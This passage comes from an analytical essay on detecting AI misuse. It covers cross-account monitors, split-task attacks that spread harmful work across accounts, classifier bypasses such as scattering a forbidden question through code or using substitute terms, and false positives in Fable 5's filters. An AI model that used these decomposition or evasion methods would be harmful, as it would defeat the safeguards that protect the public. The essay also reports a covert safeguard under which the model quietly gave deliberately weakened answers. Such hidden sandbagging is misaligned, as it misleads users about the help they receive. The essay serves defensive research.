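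| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| About to break the rule, harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule broken, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

This is a sensible way to handle preparation. At message 14 of the password theft, the monitor could ask who had authorised the email, and a security team could answer in one sentence. But a thief could lie, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did when they claimed to be testing defences, so asking helps mainly with accidents and careless agents.

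The trained monitor scored 53.0 across five benchmarks on Youden's J (recall minus the false positive rate, in percentage points), and the next best open monitor scored 46.2. The improvement is useful, but a monitor with a score of 53 could catch 63% of unsafe cases while flagging 10% of safe ones, which is far from workable in ordinary traffic.

Two other designs avoid an immediate block. DreamGuard has separate thresholds for holding an action and for blocking it, with a stricter limit on false alarms for blocks. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) sends private advice to the assistant, which can then give a safer answer. The researchers chose this approach because aggressive intervention makes an assistant refuse too many harmless requests. Advice also disrupts an innocent user less than ending the conversation does.

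A monitor should also recognise when the danger has passed. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations up to the first harmful commitment and then had the agent refuse. With nine of the ten models tested, the monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of these conversations. It usually gave the refusal a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because the agent had explained its concerns. Monitors that judged the agent's action did not flag the refusal, but most had already flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations before it.

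The Oxford team counts all of these as false positives, since the agent was about to stop anyway. A provider might disagree, because someone who has just tried to steal passwords may try again, and a record of the attempt could help identify the account. But if reviewers have time for only a few flags, they should start with the conversations in which the agent agreed to the request.

### Split tasks with harmless-looking pieces

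Individual requests in the Oxford benchmark often hint at harm, so it can't show how monitors would handle hazards that depend more purely on the combination of requests. DecompBench, published in June 2026, comes closer to testing this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes its 253 harmful tasks, which include tampering with audit records, financial crime and data theft. The tasks take place in a simulated company with working databases, code storage and messaging. Each has three to nine subtasks, with an average of six.

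To check that the subtasks looked benign, the researchers gave all 1,522 to three safety classifiers that had not been used to create them. Each classifier saw each subtask on its own, without the overall task. The classifiers labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks as benign. One person also reviewed a random sample of 150 and agreed with each classifier at least 94.7% of the time.

That is good evidence that most subtasks look harmless, but a few exceptions can affect many tasks. The classifiers each flagged about 41 to 53 subtasks. If every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, up to a fifth of the tasks would contain a flagged subtask.

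The researchers then gave the tasks to seven AI agents, first whole and then in pieces. A task counted as completed only if the agent met every condition for the attack to succeed, such as making a particular change to a database.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused any piece | Completed, whole | Completed, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
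| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Refusals explain only a small part of the failures on split tasks. Depending on the agent, 68% to 97% of the failures were ordinary errors, such as a badly formed command or a misread file. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer tasks than the smaller models from the same companies, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. Their lower completion rates are therefore weak evidence that they are safer, and future models that make fewer mistakes may complete more of these attacks.

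As a control, the researchers gave the unsplit tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified not to refuse. It refused none of the tasks but failed to complete any, so an attacker with only that model would gain a lot from a stronger agent. But GLM-5.3, which completed more than half of the split tasks, is also free to download, and no provider could monitor an attacker who ran it privately.

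DecompBench tests agents and does not include a sequential monitor. In its main test, the researchers cleared the conversation after every subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for each piece. The agent could continue only because its earlier changes remained in the company's files and databases. A monitor that reads one conversation would have seen only the current subtask.

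## Monitors that compare conversations across accounts

When an attacker gives each piece of a harmful task to a different account, the provider still receives every piece and can look for conversations that belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this quickly enough to refuse a request before the model answers it.

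They also built an attack to test it. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, received hard cybersecurity exercises and gave small parts of each one to separate GPT-5.2 agents, none of which saw a whole exercise. It solved about 37% of the exercises with the agents' help and none alone. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack.

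### From weak suspicions to a refusal

The cross-account monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers. Conversations about similar things get similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
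4. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the request.

A cluster qualifies for this joint reading by adding up weak suspicions. Let s₁ to sₖ be the k highest scores among the conversations saved in the cluster. The system sends the cluster for a joint reading when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > T,

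provided that each of the k scores is also above a minimum. The operator chooses k, T and the minimum using separate data.

Suppose k is 5, T is 2.5 and the minimum is 0.3. A conversation that scores 0.55 is mildly suspicious, and a standard monitor might well let it pass. Five such conversations about similar work add up to 2.75, which exceeds T, so the language model reads them together.

The joint reading can still clear everyone, for example if five developers have run into the same ordinary problem. Under its instructions, matching evidence from several sessions is stronger than repetition within one session, and a mention of a vulnerability is not by itself a reason to refuse a request. A single request can also trigger a joint reading if it is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright.

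### Why most users notice no delay

About 99% of requests never reach the joint reading, so they take hardly longer than they would with a standard monitor. They need only a suspicion score, which a standard monitor would produce anyway, and a search for the nearest cluster.

That search is fast because the system compares each new request with clusters of earlier conversations. If a million conversations fall into 2,000 clusters, a new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would be slower than either, since the work grows with the square of their number.

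The remaining 1% or so of requests are delayed. If a joint reading took five seconds, the average delay across all requests would be about 0.05 seconds, but the affected users would wait the full five. Many of them would probably be people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security staff.

### Results with 10 and 100 benign conversations per harmful one

Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats. In the larger test, they hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 benign ones. The table gives the results for both mixtures, with the number of refusals calculated for the same 272 harmful conversations.

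| Benign per harmful | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused | Number refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% | 64 to 84 of 2,720 |
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% | 74 of 2,720 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 of 27,200 |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% | 400 of 27,200 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% | 1,170 of 27,200 |
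| 100 | One conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% | 2,450 of 27,200 |

In the larger test, the monitor that compares accounts catches about 11 percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor when both refuse the same number of innocent conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns, it refuses fewer than half as many innocent conversations as the standard monitor.

Catching the last few campaigns requires refusing many more innocent conversations, though. The researchers used 50 attack tasks. If the 272 harmful conversations cover each task once, the stricter setting catches about 33 campaigns and refuses 400 innocent conversations, or 12 for each campaign. The looser setting catches about 10 more campaigns but refuses another 770 conversations, or roughly 80 for each extra campaign.

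A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the percentages don't show how many attacks failed. The new monitor tended to act earlier than the standard one. By one measure of the slowest detections, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. This somewhat overstates the new monitor's advantage in speed, because a missed campaign counts at its full length, and the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at the setting used, while the standard monitor caught 68.3%.

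The false positive rates may also understate what some users would see. The policy in the test forbids the kind of exploit exercise that security students solve in competitions, and according to its instructions, the monitor can block legitimate defensive work. Recorded traffic from ordinary software projects contains little such work, so a company that tests its own defences could get refusals much more often than those projects would.

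### Why rarer attacks are harder to catch

The base-rate problem from the first section applies here too. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing 147 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic.

The monitor also becomes less accurate as the proportion of benign conversations rises. With 10 benign conversations per harmful one, it could catch 87.2% of campaigns while refusing 3.09% of benign conversations. With 100, it had to refuse 4.30% of benign conversations to catch 85.0% of campaigns.

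A likely cause is that suspicion scores from harmless conversations also add up. Suppose that 1% of harmless conversations on some subject score above the minimum. A cluster of 100 would then contain about one mildly suspicious conversation, while a cluster of 10,000 would contain about 100. A rule that requires five would send the larger cluster for a joint reading even if no attacker had ever used the service. The operator can prevent this by raising the threshold T, but a small campaign may then never reach it.

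Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as the volume of benign traffic becomes very large. A major provider's traffic would probably be far more diluted with benign requests than the traffic in their hardest test, so the benefit in practice could be smaller than 11 points.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs, and could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments that a provider would normally hide.

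They found that related pieces could end up in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster looked suspicious enough to prompt an early review. The final version matches each request with several related clusters instead of one.

They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long. Each was only mildly suspicious, but together they made later requests on the same subject look more suspicious, which raised the false positive rate. The final version removes duplicates and ranks the saved conversations, so the joint reading includes only the most suspicious. That should help with weak evidence, but it may not help when an innocent conversation looks very suspicious, such as a security team's authorised test, because it would stay near the top of the ranking.

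To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to trick a model tend to repeat similar attempts across sessions and user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but then levelled off. These figures cover only attackers, so they don't measure how often the same settings would flag an innocent person who keeps returning to a sensitive subject.

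### TwinGate and the intent behind a fragment

Brown's monitor groups conversations by their content, but two fragments of one attack may have little content in common. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise fragments that serve the same goal. Their system uses only the text of each request, with no information about who sent it.

The researchers built a dataset of about 3.6 million requests, including fragments of 8,681 harmful goals. They trained an encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together and keep harmless requests away from them. They did not train it to group harmless requests together, because that could squeeze ordinary subjects into tight groups that overlap with harmful ones. A version trained to group harmless requests as well did much worse.

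Let z be the vector of a new request and z₁ to zₙ those of all earlier requests. TwinGate blocks the new request if

max (z · z₁, …, z · zₙ) > τ,

where the dot product measures how similar two vectors are and τ is a threshold. A single close match is enough, even if the earlier request passed. Two people who ask the same harmless question could therefore trigger a block. To prevent this, a second encoder first checks whether the new request nearly repeats an earlier one, and if so, the system repeats its earlier decision.

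The first fragment of a new attack always passes, since it has nothing to match. Requiring more matches makes the system slower to act and lowers its recall:

| Earlier matches required | Attacks with at least one fragment blocked | Average position of first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When one match is enough to block a request, an attacker who is eventually blocked first receives between one and two answers, on average. In the main test, TwinGate had a recall above 76% and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In live attacks, it cut the attackers' success rate from about 99% to 9%. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded no more than 18% of the time.

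The 0.2% false positive rate applies to single requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.47% for Brown's monitor, which applies to whole conversations. At 0.2% per request, someone who sent 50 requests would have a 9.5% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once if errors were independent.

Memory is another constraint. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about 6 million requests, which fill it in about an hour at the system's top speed of about 1,700 requests a second. TwinGate can merge similar old requests to save space, and it kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the traffic. The same memory could therefore cover about four hours at that speed. Recognising a campaign that lasts for weeks would still take a great deal more hardware.

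### Magnet and the capabilities a user has collected

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a much smaller record. Experts first break each known type of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks which components the user obtained. It ignores the user's stated reasons, because innocent ones are easy to invent.

Each session becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every component it produced. Magnet combines the rows with the logical operation OR:

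V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₘ.

The user's inventory V contains every component that any of the m sessions produced. Magnet flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any one attack. A reviewer can see which components the user has and which are missing, so the flag is easier to check than a suspicion score alone.

In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet compared well with two alternatives:

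| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Keeping the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Precision is also called positive predictive value, and F1 combines it with recall in a single score. The large gain comes from using any memory at all. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's advantage over the saved messages is about five more attacks caught, which could easily be chance. Magnet held up better when the researchers filled the history with repeated messages, which can push useful evidence out of a list limited to 20.

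Isak and Dressman do not report a false positive rate. If their scenarios were split evenly between attacks and harmless ones, the rate would be about 3.5%, high enough that most flags in ordinary traffic would be wrong.

The inventory also never shrinks. Suppose that an attack has five components and that a web developer has a 1% chance of innocently producing each one in any session. The chance of having produced all five is about 10% after 100 sessions and about 78% after 300. Magnet's most frequent users would therefore face the same problem of old evidence as in Brown's monitor, and they would be flagged sooner if the threshold were below five components. Removing old components from the inventory would help, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by spreading requests over a longer period.

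Magnet keeps an inventory for each user ID, so it connects a person's sessions but not their separate accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details or device identifiers, which are harder to change. Their expert list also covers only attacks that someone has already broken down into parts, much as a drug interaction list covers only known pairs.

### A test based on 24 campaigns

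*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on reconstructions of 24 cyber campaigns, including the 2025 espionage campaign. Investigators had directly observed the attackers using AI in 13 of them. In the other 11, AI use was inferred or unconfirmed. The researchers wrote the requests themselves from public reports, producing 25,400 fragments worded so that a monitor checking each request alone would pass them.

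Their detectors work on a graph, a network in which each point is an action such as reading a file. Lines connect actions that occur in the same session, involve the same file or web address, or have similar content. The detectors can then use an action's connections as well as the action itself.

Across all campaigns, seven detectors reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. The best detector scored 0.81 on the espionage campaign but only 0.06 on another, which at first suggests that it could barely detect some campaigns.

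False alarms may be another explanation for the low scores. The researchers scored each campaign against the entire set of benign actions, and the best detector's accuracy was about 95% for every campaign. When a campaign contributes very few actions, accuracy depends almost entirely on the benign ones, so the detector must have wrongly flagged about 5% of them. That many false alarms will far outnumber a small campaign's actions, even if the detector recognises all of them. Mehta and colleagues also attribute the low scores to the small number of examples.

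A rate of 5% per action would be unworkable in live use, since an agent can take dozens of actions in one session. The benign data may also have made the test too easy. A language model generated it to resemble the attack records, and the researchers acknowledge that there may still be differences a detector could exploit. They also appear to have split the data between training and testing by sample instead of by campaign, so the results are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a new kind of campaign.

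The four systems keep different records and count errors in different units, so their scores don't provide a ranking:

| System | What it keeps | What it can link | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Suspicious conversations, in clusters | Accounts | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations |
| TwinGate | Vectors of earlier requests | Requests from anyone | Over 76% of attacks | Under 0.2% of requests |
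| Magnet | Capabilities each user has obtained | Sessions of one user | 75.0% of attacks | Perhaps 3.5% of scenarios |
| FragBench's best detector | A network of actions | Sessions | F1 of 0.96 for actions | About 5% of actions |

### When innocent people ask for the same pieces

Attacks are hardest for a monitor to detect when many innocent users ask for the same things as the attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates this situation with 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse as a whole. The researchers divided the tasks into 365 pieces and collected 11,393 harmless requests for those pieces. Bowen Sun, who led this work, also led the earlier work on TwinGate.

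The researchers allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They assumed the attacker could use accounts the provider could not link. Within those limits, adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown's monitor stopped no attacks. The best of the other practical methods reduced the attackers' success rate only from 100% to 97.6% in the main test.

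Three accounts that each ask for one piece of a hazardous procedure could belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who will not. If the provider sees the same text, timing and account details in both cases, any monitor must treat them alike, however well it understands the requests.

The paper also calculates what protection would cost. To stop a task, the monitor needs to block only one essential piece, and the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest innocent people request. Let D be the number of innocent requests for these cheapest pieces, added up over all tasks. If the monitor can refuse B innocent requests and the attacker gets one try, the lowest success rate it can guarantee for every task is

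1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D. In the researchers' data, D is 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean refusing 17.5% of the 11,393 harmless requests. With a limit of 1%, or about 114 refusals, attackers would still succeed about 94% of the time. Further tries would only improve their chances.

This result depends on how many innocent people want the same pieces. In one test with one harmless request for each attacker request, a monitor stayed within the limits and cut the first-try success rate to about 40%. The harmless requests were also artificial, and nobody outside the providers knows how common such requests are in practice. Thousands of innocent people probably ask a routine programming question, while very few may ask a specialised laboratory question.

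The provider can also improve detection by getting more information. For example, if the innocent requests come from established accounts and the attack comes from new ones, the monitor can treat new accounts more cautiously. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs reliable links between accounts, a real barrier to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

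### The privacy cost of a longer memory

Each of these remedies burdens honest users. Linking accounts reliably may require identity checks, payment details or device records from everyone, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

The monitors' records also raise privacy concerns. Brown's monitor saves the text of suspicious conversations and has a language model read different users' conversations together. TwinGate can work from vectors instead of text, but the vectors still contain information about what people asked. Magnet's record is tiny, but it is still a lasting profile of what each user might be able to do. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping TwinGate's records indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

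*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which concerns psychological harm from chatbots, proposes limits for monitoring in general. Providers could analyse only the AI's responses, encrypt the results and delete them once they are no longer needed. Magnet already analyses only responses, although a response often reveals the question. The paper also advises against using detections to judge individual users. A misuse monitor can't follow that advice, because its purpose is to decide which requests or accounts to stop.

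Anthropic has cited the need to compare requests as a reason for keeping data. Some business customers had zero data retention, meaning the company did not store their prompts or the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from 9 June 2026 those customers had to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. The company explained that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", and gave espionage and data extortion as examples.

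Thirty days would have been about enough to detect and map the 2025 espionage campaign, but a slower campaign could outlast the record.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations stored under the policy. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated safety flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

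Business customers objected anyway. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule had made it difficult for them to use the models with sensitive information, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. By 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

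Different rules apply to individual users. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these periods for its consumer plans:

| Type of data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Chats the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

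False positives therefore affect privacy as well as convenience. If a provider applied the two-year rule to every conversation that a cross-account monitor refused, a false positive rate of 1.47% would add 14,700 of every million innocent conversations to the long-term record. These conversations are also likely to be among the more sensitive, since they looked suspicious.

A court can also require a provider to keep chats beyond its stated retention period. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, describes a US court order from May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even after users deleted them. At the time, Google's default retention period for Gemini activity was 18 months.

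Keeping data in storage that the customer controls reduces how much the AI company holds, but it makes comparisons between customers harder. A monitor that works within one customer's store could still detect someone using that customer's stolen login for a series of attacks. Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Detecting an attack spread across several customers would require some information, such as a vector or a suspicion score, to leave each store.

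## False positives in Claude Fable 5's misuse filters

A provider that cannot reliably recognise a task split across several requests can instead block so much of a dangerous subject that an attacker cannot collect the pieces. Anthropic did this with biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The filters also caught a great many ordinary questions, and the company spent the summer narrowing the filters.

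### How the filters work

The filters are classifiers, monitors that Anthropic trains to tell harmful traffic from harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version, which Anthropic built in four steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explaining high-school chemistry and blocks purifying restricted chemicals.
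2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions and answers for each category.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or disguise them with known jailbreaks.
4. The developers train the classifiers on the results, along with a pool of harmless questions and answers.

One classifier reads the user's question. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To change what the filter blocks, the developers edit a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Listing the permitted subjects matters as much as listing the forbidden ones, because otherwise the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

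Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It stopped over 95% of automated attacks, but the human testing was done on the prototype, not on this version.

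### Why the filter reads question and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways to get past classifiers that check questions and answers separately. An attacker could scatter the parts of a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model use substitute terms, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so that the answer looked like a recipe to a classifier that had not seen the question.

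Both methods create a small combination hazard inside one exchange. The researchers' solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer alongside the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so they added a cheaper first stage. This is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes while it writes. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. For that traffic, the final score is

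0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The researchers also trained the probe not to flag the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can start with the same words, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those words an intermediate harm score. Their method puts most of the weight on the passages with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless.

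| System | Refused on live traffic | Serious breaches found by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its refusal rate as 87% lower than the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The rate is only about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table, and two of the other systems refused less. The security improvement is also uncertain, because at the old system's rate testers would have found about four serious breaches in 198,000 attempts on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

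A refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries, is still very low by the standards of the monitors in earlier sections. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 refusals could be correct. The filter could be this selective partly because it covered a narrow set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The launch in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Flagged requests fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

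Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but that rate could still include every session on a particular subject. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry, the filter could interrupt all of them and no others. Biology students would then run into the filter constantly, even though most users, such as programmers, would hardly notice it.

An outside test gives some idea of what that student would have seen. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects:

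| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the questions that Fable 5's filter blocked was about natural selection in giraffes. The test shows that the filter reacted to the subject of biology, although the gap between high-school biology and virology is small enough to be due to chance. In the coding tool used for the test, a block produced an error message instead of a fallback. Such an error can halt a longer job that is otherwise unrelated to biology.

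Users made similar complaints. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Three days after the launch, the complaint was that the filters blocked too little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

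Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Honest programmers therefore got more false alarms because of a bypass that, according to the company, gave attackers nothing new. A provider under pressure has good reason to accept more false alarms, because a single miss can take its product off the market, while the harm from false alarms is spread over many users who each lose a little.

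### Visible and hidden safeguards

The safeguard on AI development drew a separate protest because users could not see it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the dispute to one paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and risks. If asked for help with work such as building the infrastructure to train large AI models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer.

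Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Hiding a safeguard does help against attackers, who may not notice that they need to rewrite their requests.

The same secrecy harms honest users more than a visible block does. Someone who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, use another model or report the mistake, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. The provider also learns less about false positives, since users cannot report errors they do not know about.

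Critics were angry about both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering others, increasing its power over them.

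Anthropic apologised on 10 June and promised to make the safeguard visible. It then revised the system card to say that the safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought dropping the whole category would be much better.

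### The safety margin

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier and published a diagram to explain the change. The diagram arranges requests in a line from harmless to harmful, with four zones:

| Zone | June filter | August filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Allowed | Allowed |
| Very probably harmless (the safety margin) | Blocked | More of it allowed |
| Dual-use, meaning useful for both medicine and weapons | Blocked | Blocked |
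| Clearly harmful | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic deliberately blocks the second zone as a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, so setting the boundary well within the range of harmless requests makes harmful ones less likely to get through. A minor jailbreak may also get an attacker only as far as the margin, where the answers are of little use. The company had explained the same idea for cybersecurity in June, when it said that Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

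A wide margin also protects against split tasks, even if the filter has no memory of earlier requests. Suppose an attack needs answers to seven harmless-looking biology questions. If the filter blocks nearly all biology, the attacker gets almost no answers from Fable 5, and nobody has to work out that the questions are related. If the filter had an 80% chance of blocking each question independently, and the attacker had one try at each, the chance of getting all seven answers would be about 1 in 78,000. With a 20% chance of blocking each question, it would be 21%. An attacker who could reword blocked questions would do better in both cases.

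This protection gets weaker as the margin shrinks. The August filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so an attack that needs one of them should still fail. An attack made entirely of requests that look like coursework becomes easier, so the provider has to rely more on other defences, such as comparing conversations across accounts.

The fallback also limits the protection, because a blocked question still gets an answer from a weaker model. That model, Opus 4.8, answered every exam question in the outside test, so an attacker who needed only textbook facts could have collected them all. The filter does withhold whatever Fable 5 can do better than Opus 4.8, which is the help Anthropic is most worried about.

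### What an 85% reduction leaves out

Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework would usually reach Fable 5, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. By then the fallback model was the newer Opus 5.

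The 85% counts fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. In the invented example below, two new filters both achieve it:

| Requests sent to the fallback | Old filter | New filter A | New filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 990 | 140 | 145 |
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Filter A catches as much misuse as the old filter did, but filter B misses half of what the old filter caught. To tell them apart, we need to know what share of the same set of harmful requests each one catches. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate for biology.

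Some users may also benefit much more than the average suggests, and others much less. The new filter mostly stopped blocking everyday questions, so a patient might see nearly all the interruptions disappear while a virologist sees little change. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced changes to the cybersecurity filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. The article repeats the 85% figure for biology, but this was probably the August improvement and not a second one, since Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

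Part of the cybersecurity reduction comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often look. Allowing requests that used to be blocked reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling good requests from bad ones.

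### Whether more misuse got through

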